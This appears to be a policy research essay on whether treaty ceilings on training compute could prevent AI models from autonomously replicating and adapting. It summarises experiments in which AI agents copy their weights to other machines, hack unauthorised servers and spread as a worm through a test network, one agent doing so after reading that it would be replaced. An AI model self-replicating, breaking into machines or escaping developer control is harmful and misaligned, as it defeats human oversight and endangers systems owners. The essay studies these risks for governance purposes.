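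A law meant to prevent ARA would have to let the government act on a model's capability alone. The narrower draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress in October 2026 might not allow this. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model that could survive alone but had shown no sign of trying might not pose an imminent risk.

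The waiting period would give evaluators more time but would not by itself keep a model from escaping. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that 60- to 90-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and 14-day waits by about two weeks.

Amodei would also keep developers liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own. This seems right for replication. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to test before publishing, but damages could exceed what the company can pay, and a court order would not retrieve the copies.

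### When a test comes too late

Defenders of a ceiling reply that by the time a finished model is tested, the dangerous model already exists. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against schemes that only block dangerous deployments, because companies' security is too weak to stop a foreign state from stealing their work. A thief could run a model that the regulator had barred from release. A thief could also steal the training methods, even if the company never built the model.

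Amodei's outline partly meets this objection by requiring an assessment when training begins. But at that point assessors would have only the developer's plans and the results of earlier models. To block a run, they would have to predict what it would produce, partly from its planned compute. The scheme would therefore need some of the same forecasts as a compute ceiling, though assessors could also consider other evidence.

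Tests may also fail to detect new capabilities in larger systems, or stronger versions of known ones, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. With unclear standards and strong commercial pressure, auditors might approve models they should stop. Lifland shares the worry about disputed judgements but still thinks the government should be able to block models, because the alternative is trusting the companies.

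A treaty also faces the problem of trust between rival states. Westover argues that a promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe, whereas an immediate halt is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice. The United States and China might also be reluctant to let each other's inspectors test their best models. A compute limit has the advantage that outsiders can verify it without access to the models.

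The objection that tests miss things also counts against a ceiling tied to ARA, because negotiators would need the same tests to estimate C*. A very low ceiling like MIRI's leaves a wider margin for such errors when new models are trained. For existing models that turn out to be capable of ARA, governments would still have to rely on identity checks, repairs and other measures that work after release.

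## Whether the capability can be tied to an amount of training compute

No published test has shown a model capable of ARA, so nobody can work out C*, the least training compute that could produce such a model, from existing models. However, researchers have measured self-replication on the bottom two rungs of the ladder. Some of the models that succeeded have published sizes and roughly known amounts of training data, which is enough to estimate how much training compute it took to reach those rungs and whether that amount is stable.

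### Copying onto a machine the researchers supplied

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University described their experiments in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave every model the same scaffolding, credentials for a second machine and an instruction to replicate itself there. The agent had to transfer its weights and scaffolding, install the necessary software, and start both the model and the agent program. The researchers had left some packages off the installation list, so the agent also had to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately and answered a greeting.

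Each of 32 models from nine families had ten trials, and 11 succeeded at least once. The paper is inconsistent about these numbers. Its list of models has 32 entries, but some passages give 30 models, eight families or nine successful models, and the success rate at 14 billion parameters is 10 per cent in one place and 30 per cent in another. Mistral-Large-2411, with 123 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, both succeeded in 70 per cent of trials. With ten trials each, one lucky run raises a model's success rate by ten percentage points, so the results can distinguish models that never succeeded from those that often did, but not much more.

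Within a family, larger and newer models generally completed more of the steps. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 scored 32 per cent higher on the study's milestones than the same-sized version of Llama 3.1, released less than five months earlier. Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.694 between success rates and scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability. LiveBench scores therefore account for about half of the variation in success rates (0.694^2 ≈ 0.48). No model with a LiveBench score below 39 succeeded. More parameters did not always help, since Qwen2.5-72B needed more steps on average than Qwen2.5-32B.

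The researchers then tested Qwen2.5-72B under harder conditions. In some runs the second machine lacked basic tools or enough disk space, and in another the agent read a notice that its operators were about to replace it. The researchers saw successful copies under these conditions but did not report success rates.

These tests cover only the most basic level of autonomous replication. The agents' project folder contained scripts for starting the model, so the remaining work was ordinary system administration. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without AI, and people have contained most of them.

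### Copying onto a machine the agent had to break into

The research group Palisade tested the next step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent the address of a machine it had no permission to use. The agent had to find a security flaw, take control of the machine, and install a model and its scaffolding there. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests.

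| Model | Working copies, out of runs without a refusal | Success rate | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
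| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure skill at breaking into a machine and setting up a model there. If a company's model tried to escape this way, the model running on the new machine would be weaker than the original.

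The targets were also easy, each with a single simple flaw, no defences, and chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle for a real agent, but they did not test this. The samples were small, so the 33 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B is compatible with a true rate of about 22 to 47 per cent.

Excluding refusals makes a large difference for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which refused in 77 of 124 runs. Excluding them is the right choice for estimating what someone could do with an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. It could still overstate a model's capability if the instructions that avoided a refusal were also more helpful.

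In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B was given a single instruction and spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, so that copies were running in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. But such chains are fragile. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs against the first target, 9 per cent against the second and 6 per cent against the third. At those rates, an agent with one attempt at each target would complete the chain about once in a thousand tries.

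Over nine months, Claude improved almost entirely at the steps that follow the break-in. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and had a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in 35 of 36 runs. The newer model was better at moving a very large file and getting it to run. Any company would want these skills in a software engineer, so developers will keep improving them for commercial reasons.

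For a compute limit, the most useful comparison is between the two 35-billion-parameter models. The older one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), and the newer one's name indicates the same active number. Both ran with the same scaffolding on the same type of chip. The older model made no working copies in 25 runs, and the newer one made 4 in 31. Alibaba released the older model on 24 February 2026, according to Qwen's project page (2026), and the Palisade paper is dated 7 May, so the improvement took less than eleven weeks.

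There were only four successes, and if the two versions were equally good, all four would come from the newer one by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The break-in stage gives stronger evidence of a difference, because the older version took control of the target in 9 of 25 runs and the newer in 25 of 31, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The older version then failed to copy itself in all nine of those runs, but a model with the newer version's success rate at that stage would also fail nine times in a row about a fifth of the time.

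The two versions are the same size, but they may not have used the same amount of training compute. Alibaba has not published how much data it used for either one, and the newer version may be the older one with further training. Still, an inspector who knew only the number of parameters would have had no reason to treat them differently.

### How much compute these models took

The formula C = 6ND gives rough totals for the Qwen models that succeeded.

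| Model | N (active parameters) | D (training tokens) | Estimated C (FLOP) | What the estimate assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | Same D as the 72B model | Rung 1, 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.8 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 | Same D as the 72B model | Rung 1, 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | Published D | Rung 1, rate unclear |
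| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 36 trillion | **6.5 × 10^23** | D assumed; N same as Qwen3.5 version | Rung 2, 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 36 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | D assumed; N taken from the name | Rung 2, 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 36 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 | D assumed; all parameters active | Rung 2, 33% |

The weakest assumption is the 36 trillion tokens, because Alibaba has published no count for these newer models. The number is plausible for the company. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that a similar earlier model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 40 trillion tokens. The totals in the table leave out post-training. MIRI adds 10 per cent for it to the estimate for Qwen2.5-72B, but newer models may need more.

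Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would have been lawful under the strictest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, even if the estimate of its training compute is moderately wrong. It would have exceeded the ceiling only if Alibaba had trained it on more than 55 trillion tokens or used more than half as much compute for post-training as for pretraining.

The model passed only an easy version of rung 2, so its success does not show that C* is below 10^24. The failures of smaller models do not set a lower bound on C* either, since better scaffolding or further training might let them succeed. The experiments show that self-replication in a laboratory is possible below 10^24 FLOP, but they did not measure the higher rungs. A ceiling based on the literal wording of the Beijing red line, under which no system should be able to copy itself, would already have to be lower than any in the published treaty drafts.

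### Larger models behind the small ones

The estimate for the small model could also be misleading if Alibaba made the model by distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". These outputs may include the teacher's written answers and the probabilities it gives to every possible next word. The probabilities contain more information than the one word that follows in a text.

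Alibaba used this method for the previous generation of small Qwen models. According to the company's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it gave them strong reasoning abilities with "remarkably reduced costs and efforts". If the company did the same for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP in the table leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A teacher that used 20 billion parameters for each token and trained on the same 36 trillion tokens would have taken 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to about 5 × 10^24. A treaty would have forbidden the student only if it counted the teacher's training compute as well.

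Counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total is fair in principle but hard to do. One teacher may have many students, and negotiators would have to decide whether the teacher's full compute counts toward each of them. A developer can also train on answers bought from another company's model, whose training compute is a trade secret. Researchers who want to exclude distilled models from their data often cannot tell which models are distilled.

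Distillation also gives supporters of a ceiling an argument. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that if small models are good only because someone first trained a large one, their low training compute is less worrying for governance. A ceiling that stopped new large models would then also hold back the small models distilled from them. However, MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep running existing large models, and anyone could go on collecting their answers for distillation.

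Distillation may also depend less on a powerful teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that students learned from teachers weaker than themselves, and that larger teachers did not always give better results. In one test, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than one with 8 billion. Even the larger teacher took only about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The experiments cover the early, general stage of training, and it is uncertain whether the result holds for the skills an agent needs. If it does, developers under a compute ceiling could keep distilling from lawful models.

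### How fast the requirement falls

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C_0 today comes within reach of a ceiling L after

t = log(C_0 / L) / log(g) years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
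| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The threefold estimate uses models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale and estimates about sixfold. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included gains from post-training, and got 16-fold or 60-fold depending on how it averaged the results.

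MIRI's method is the simplest. It takes a score on an index of ten benchmarks and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that did so with less compute than any before. A line through these points gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score. Two Qwen models provide a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute and beat it on the benchmarks. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the models that copied themselves in the Fudan test, where success rose with general ability. Models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP may therefore have been able to pass that test by the spring of 2025.

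A critic in the comments called the method unreliable because the yearly fall ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold, depending on the score and on which compute estimates the analysis included. Newer models may also do well partly because developers train with benchmarks in mind, or because the models use more computation on each answer. These are good reasons not to rely on the 60-fold figure. The critic still agreed that three-fold was too low, and made a forecast close to the analysis's own. For one score that had taken 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2025, the critic predicted a 13-fold fall within a year, while the forecast in the analysis was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200. A treaty reviewed every two years would therefore have to allow for anything from a 4-fold to a 40,000-fold fall between reviews.

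It's also unclear whether any of these rates would apply to ARA. They describe how quickly developers match what another model can already do. Those developers know that the goal is possible and can often distil from the model that reached it. If no model capable of ARA exists, developers have neither advantage, and C* may fall more slowly than benchmark scores suggest.

A ceiling might slow progress further. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements in method help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a sparse design saves 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Developers confined to small runs would gain less from such methods and might not discover them. But 10^24 FLOP is not small on this scale, so this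 effect would reduce the pressure to lower the ceiling without removing it.

### Frontier models below 10^26

Speaking for Anthropic in December, Kaplan said that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, counting post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these models include some that advanced the frontier. A LessWrong post by backslashN quotes Kaplan as saying that many had used "considerably less".

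The statement does not cover every model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that post, thinks the largest Claude models probably exceeded 10^26 and guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fell below it. If the guess is right, the model with the 81 per cent success rate in the Palisade test used less than a tenth of the compute allowed under the 10^27 ceiling that Aguirre gives as an example. That ceiling might still serve its purpose of stopping a runaway to superintelligence, but it would allow models that are strong self-replicators.

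Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would miss some capable models and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. These proposals are for a threshold that triggers duties. A ceiling would be harder to set, because a prohibition at 10^25 might cover many models that businesses already use, while one at 10^26 would allow most of the year's Claude models.

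In Kaplan's data, a model's prediction error is also only loosely tied to its abilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same error after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower error than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure error on different texts, so their errors can be safely compared only within one company. Even so, someone who knew these models' pre-training compute and predicted their errors perfectly would have misjudged which was more capable.

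### What compute predicts when methods stand still

None of this makes compute useless as a predictor. Ho and colleagues model the capability S of an AI system as

S = k log(C) + b,

where C is training compute, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. With k and b fixed, every level of capability has its own amount of compute. When b rises, less compute is enough. On this view the trouble with a ceiling is a changing b, and a negotiator who could hold b still would have a usable number. The estimate of k is itself shaky, since it rests on 12 models from three generations of Llama.

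In the replication experiments, models trained with more compute did better than others of the same generation. Assuming each Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter version took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and did not succeed in the Fudan experiments. The 14-billion version took 1.6 × 10^24 and succeeded in 30 per cent of trials, and the 32-billion version took 3.5 × 10^24 and succeeded in 70 per cent. In the Palisade test, the model trained with more compute did better in both the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 generations. Qwen3.6-27B beat a model of the same generation with a larger file because it uses all its parameters for every token and its training took about nine times as much compute. Anyone who wants to regulate models by a single number therefore has good reason to choose training compute over model size.

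Qwen2.5-72B, however, was not clearly better than the 32-billion-parameter version, and the larger Qwen3.5 model had different scaffolding from the smaller one. Even so, a limit of 10^24 FLOP set in September 2024 would have separated the Qwen2.5 models that could copy themselves from those that could not, but by May 2026 a model below that limit was passing a harder test.

A treaty could require inspectors to measure the threshold again for each generation of models. They would test a family of models at several sizes, find the smallest that passed and set the ceiling somewhat below the compute used to train it. Kaplan notes that pre-training loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, so inspectors might not have to wait for every run to finish. This method would work well for self-replication, where some models pass and others fail. For ARA, someone would first have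 to build a model that passes, which is what the treaty is meant to prevent. Until then, negotiators can only extrapolate from models that manage parts of the task and guess how much more compute the remaining parts require.

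## Whether scaffolding and further training lift a capped model over the line

After a developer has declared a model's training compute, people can still improve the model by writing better scaffolding, training it a little more, or letting it compute for longer on each problem. Any of these could make a capped model capable of ARA years after inspectors approved it. Each can also lower C*, the least training compute that could produce a model capable of ARA.

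### What a ceiling would count

| Way to improve a finished model | What changes | Would a ceiling on training compute count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: tools, memory, supplied information, several agents working together | The software around the model | No |
| Post-training: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The weights | Depends on the treaty |
| More inference: longer reasoning, or many attempts from which the agent picks the best | The computation spent on each task | No |

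These categories overlap. For example, reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning, teaches a model to work through problems in steps, which makes it use more inference on each answer. The usual counts also leave out some of the computation behind post-training. An article by the research group Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter gives the example of reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Of the treaty drafts, the one by Scher and colleagues is the strictest on post-training. It sets a limit of 10^23 FLOP but doesn't require developers to declare runs below 10^22.

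### A worm that ran on a small model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reports the most direct test of what scaffolding can add. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of methods, so repairing a few flaws stops them. The team, mainly at the University of Toronto and the University of Cambridge, built a worm that used a language model to work out a separate approach to each machine. They chose an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and did not train it further, so anything they added to its abilities came from scaffolding.

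The researchers built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines that resembled a company's, with servers, workstations and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. Every run began with one agent on one machine, and nobody helped it afterwards. On average, the agents took control of 23.1 machines and started copies of themselves on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most.

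The agents correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82 per cent of attempts but gained full control in only 44 per cent. When an attempt failed, other copies tried the same machine again, often with a different plan, until one succeeded. Repeated attempts made up for much of the model's unreliability, so a tester who gave the model one attempt at each machine would have badly underestimated how far it could spread.

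The main runs did not test whether the worm could copy its own model. The researchers had only 30 chips for all 15 runs, so every copy used a shared pool of models outside the target network. In a separate test, they gave the agent full access to a machine with a suitable chip and required it to start the model there as well. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 when the new copy could use the shared pool. Agents therefore gained access to machines in the main runs, as on rung 2 of the ladder, without moving any weights, and made complete copies only in the separate test, on a machine the researchers had handed over, which is rung 1.

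The network was also unusually easy to spread through. Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness on every machine, installed no defensive software, and let every machine reach every other. They say the results measure how well the agents reasoned about each weakness, not whether the agents could find rare targets or evade defenders. To limit misuse, they also withheld many details of the scaffolding, so outsiders can't easily check which parts mattered.

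For a treaty, the most important missing detail is how much compute was used to train the model. The paper describes the model only as an open-weight release from 2025, and models of that size fall on both sides of the strictest proposed ceiling, 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that Qwen3-30B-A3B falls below it and gpt-oss-120B above it, and either would fit in 80 gigabytes if stored at half a byte per parameter. The study shows that a small model can spread through a weakly defended network, but not that a model trained below the ceiling would do as well. The Palisade experiment is better evidence on that point, since a model probably below the ceiling broke into a machine and copied its own weights there.

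### Missing knowledge or missing ability

Guan and colleagues explain their result by separating what a model knows from how well it reasons. A small model can store fewer specialised facts in its weights, but scaffolding can look them up and supply them when the model needs them. They think earlier evaluators underestimated small models because the models lacked information, and that existing small models make good enough decisions to be dangerous.

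Their best evidence comes from three machines whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised anything about them. When given the published information about these flaws, the agents took control of the machine in 41 of 67 attempts.

The failures only partly fit the explanation. In two-thirds of the failed attempts to take control, the agent chose a suitable approach but carried it out badly. This is evidence that the model could plan, but it lacked practical skill as well as facts. The agents were so unreliable at installing copies of themselves that the researchers wrote scaffolding tools for most of the steps and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. With these tools, the agents installed a copy on 88 per cent of the machines they controlled. All 15 runs used the same model and scaffolding, so they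 do not measure how much the scaffolding added.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much supplied knowledge helps agents. It tested them on 87 professional tasks with and without "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with example files or short programs. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffolding, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and from 29.5 to 48.4 per cent on cybersecurity tasks. With the same scaffolding, the small model DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 44.7 per cent of the tasks with skills, slightly more than the 42.1 per cent that Claude Opus 4.7 passed without them.

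The exact gains are uncertain. *SkillsBench* compares models that used different scaffolding. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, also found that one scaffolding listed 48 built-in skills even in some runs meant to have none. Comparisons within one scaffolding, like the one between DeepSeek and Claude, are less affected.

When Li and colleagues had three leading models write their own instructions, or skills, before each task, the models scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. A rogue agent may therefore depend on people for the knowledge it lacks. But a person needs to write the instructions only once, because every copy of the agent can use the same text. Li and colleagues found about two million skills in public collections, though few would be relevant to replication.

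### Translating improvements into training compute

Expressing these improvements in FLOP makes them easier to compare with a ceiling. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) does this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same improvement. If a model trained with C FLOP and then enhanced performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with C′ FLOP, the gain is C′/C.

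Suppose new scaffolding lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do as well on a task as a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP does without it. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would allow the first model and forbid the second.

One of the 2023 calculations shows where such numbers come from. Researchers had improved the program that chooses among a model's answers to maths problems, and the score rose by 8 points. A model with about 200 times as much training compute scored 20 points higher on the same test. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8 points are worth

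200^(8/20) ≈ 8,

or an eightfold gain. If the larger model had scored only 10 points higher, the same improvement would have counted as a gain of about 70. A large gain can therefore mean that an enhancement works very well, or merely that extra training does little for that particular test.

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20. They also took little compute. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, which is less than 10^22 FLOP for a model at a 10^24 ceiling. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let a developer use that much without telling anyone. Combining several enhancements would probably yield less than the product of their gains, but Davidson and colleagues had too little data to say how much less.

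The measure is least reliable for agents. A model without scaffolding cannot act, so most agent tasks have no unenhanced model to compare with. Davidson and colleagues did find one coding test that models can attempt without tools. On that test, an agent based on GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, a gain of more than 10, while using about 80 times as much inference. Nobody can calculate such a gain for ARA as a whole.

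### Reasoning training and longer inference

More recent estimates concern reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent, and its reasoning model o1-high scored 77 per cent. Epoch AI thinks o1-high was probably GPT-4o with further training that took less than a tenth of the pre-training compute. Both models are now old, but the comparison is useful because little else seems to have changed between them.

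In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the compute-equivalent gain on that test at about 9. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10, but the plausible range for the Claude models ran from 1 to 100. About a tenth of a larger set of benchmarks showed almost no improvement. Gains were largest in subjects such as maths and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. An agent can also easily check whether a new copy of itself is running, but it would find it much harder to learn during training whether it could stay hidden for a year.

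For the Claude models, Epoch AI attributes about half of the improvement to the training itself and half to the longer reasoning it makes possible. Because gains multiply, each half of a tenfold gain is a gain of a little over threefold (the square root of ten). A treaty that counts post-training would count the computation behind the first half but not the second, which comes from inference each time someone later runs the model.

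Spending far more on inference might produce a larger gain. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks. The estimate dates from early 2025 and holds only within limits, because a model that never finds the right answer gains nothing from more attempts.

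An agent that has to support itself would often be unable to afford much more inference. Suppose a freelance job pays $5 and normally takes 10 cents of computing. With 100 times as much inference, the computing costs $10 and the agent loses money. The agent could still save up for a rare problem that threatens its survival, such as having to find a new host after a shutdown. Extra inference is more likely to get an agent past occasional obstacles than to make its ordinary work profitable.

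### Whether weak models gain less

If scaffolding helped weak models only slightly, a low ceiling would be safer than the compute-equivalent gains suggest. The 2026 results on agent tasks conflict on whether it does. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2 to 38.8 per cent of a set of software repair tasks, depending on the scaffolding. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 varied much less, from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, which suggests that stronger models need less help.

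In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted this before collecting any data, but the results contradicted the prediction. The experiment compared three kinds of scaffolding and five models on general office and research questions. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffolding mattered most for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, whose score varied by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. One kind of scaffolding also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

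The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models with one simple and one complex scaffolding. On routine software repairs, the complex scaffolding added 6 points for the weakest Qwen model and 2.7 for the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest and strongest gained little on repairs, while those in between gained more. The paper suggests that a weak model cannot follow a complicated workflow, whereas a strong one can often do the job without it. When the task was to write a whole program from scratch, only the newest and strongest models consistently benefited from the complex scaffolding.

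Supplying models with knowledge produces a similar pattern. The weakest model in *SkillsBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4 points from written instructions, while the mid-ranking GLM 5.1 gained almost 26. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that small models generally gained relatively more than larger ones from the same company, but in its tests Kimi K2.6 gained only 7 points, compared with 21 in *SkillsBench*. In November, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) still described the effect of model size as contested.

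Scaffolding seems to help most when a model can almost do the task already. ARA is long and open-ended, which makes it more like writing a program from scratch than repairing one. If the pattern holds for ARA, scaffolding would help models far below C* little and those just below it a great deal. A ceiling far below C* would then be safer than its margin in FLOP suggests, and one just under C* would be less safe. But as training methods improve, each new generation trained under the same ceiling would come closer to the point where scaffolding helps most.

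### Rungs that scaffolding has not reached

No published experiment shows scaffolding raising a small model to rung 3, where an agent earns enough to support itself, or to rung 4, where it survives opposition. The worm had no income and needed none, because it used machines it had taken over. It did not have to hide because nobody was looking for it, and the researchers had deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide.

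An agent could learn from written instructions how to open an account or look for clients, but the instructions could not give it a legal identity or a good reputation. They would also go out of date as banks and cloud companies changed their checks. The agent could look up the changes, much as the worm used newly published information, but it would need to work out a response before running out of money.

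Even models much stronger than a capped model had not clearly reached the higher levels of replication ability by the end of 2025. METR judged then that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk of rogue replication. That judgement is about a year old and covers a single model, so it is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. It is more relevant to capped models, which will often resemble the leading models of an earlier year.

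### Testing a capped model before calling it safe

A test that uses only one scaffolding can miss much of what a model can do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent with one scaffolding and 34 per cent with another. GPT-5 scored 46 per cent with the first and 12 per cent with the second.

However, such gaps partly reflect how bad the worse scaffolding is. How far the best future scaffolding will surpass today's competent scaffolding matters more for safety. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own fairly simple scaffolding with two commercial products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well with METR's scaffolding and Anthropic's, and GPT-5 probably did slightly worse with OpenAI's than with METR's.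 For strong models on long software tasks, testers may therefore already be getting close to the best performance that current scaffolding allows.

Nobody can test scaffolding that does not exist yet, so Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available enhancements, treating the result as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer. For example, a regulator could count a task as passed if the model succeeds once in ten attempts. For ARA, testers could also give the model a working bank account, ready-made installation tools and expert instructions, then see whether it could manage the rest. If it failed even with this help, better scaffolding would be less likely to enable it to achieve ARA later. If it succeeded, it might still fall short of ARA, but its developer would have a good reason not to publish the weights.

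A company that keeps the weights to itself can also repeat the tests whenever better scaffolding appears, and withdraw the model if necessary.

### What treaty drafters could do

Drafters could count all post-training toward the ceiling. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes counting fine-tuning under the former American threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. That rule would have missed the post-training of o1-high if Epoch AI is right that it used less than a tenth of the original compute. The rule will matter more as developers move compute from pre-training to post-training. GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

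Counting all training compute toward the limit would still preserve most of the gain from reasoning training. Suppose reasoning training takes a fifth as much compute as pre-training, the ratio Epoch AI gives for an early DeepSeek reasoning model. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP in total could spend 8.3 × 10^23 on pre-training and the remaining sixth, 1.7 × 10^23, on reasoning training. If reasoning training gives a tenfold gain, the result would perform like an ordinary model trained with 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

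Many later improvements would also be too small for inspectors to notice. Guan and colleagues cite work by Wei and others in which eight hours on one H100 chip, or the equivalent, improved a 32-billion-parameter model's performance on cybersecurity tasks by more than 40 per cent. At full speed, the chip would perform about 3 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, roughly 1/350 of the smallest run a developer would have to declare under the draft by Scher and colleagues. A chip with a tenth of the speed could do the same work in just over three days.

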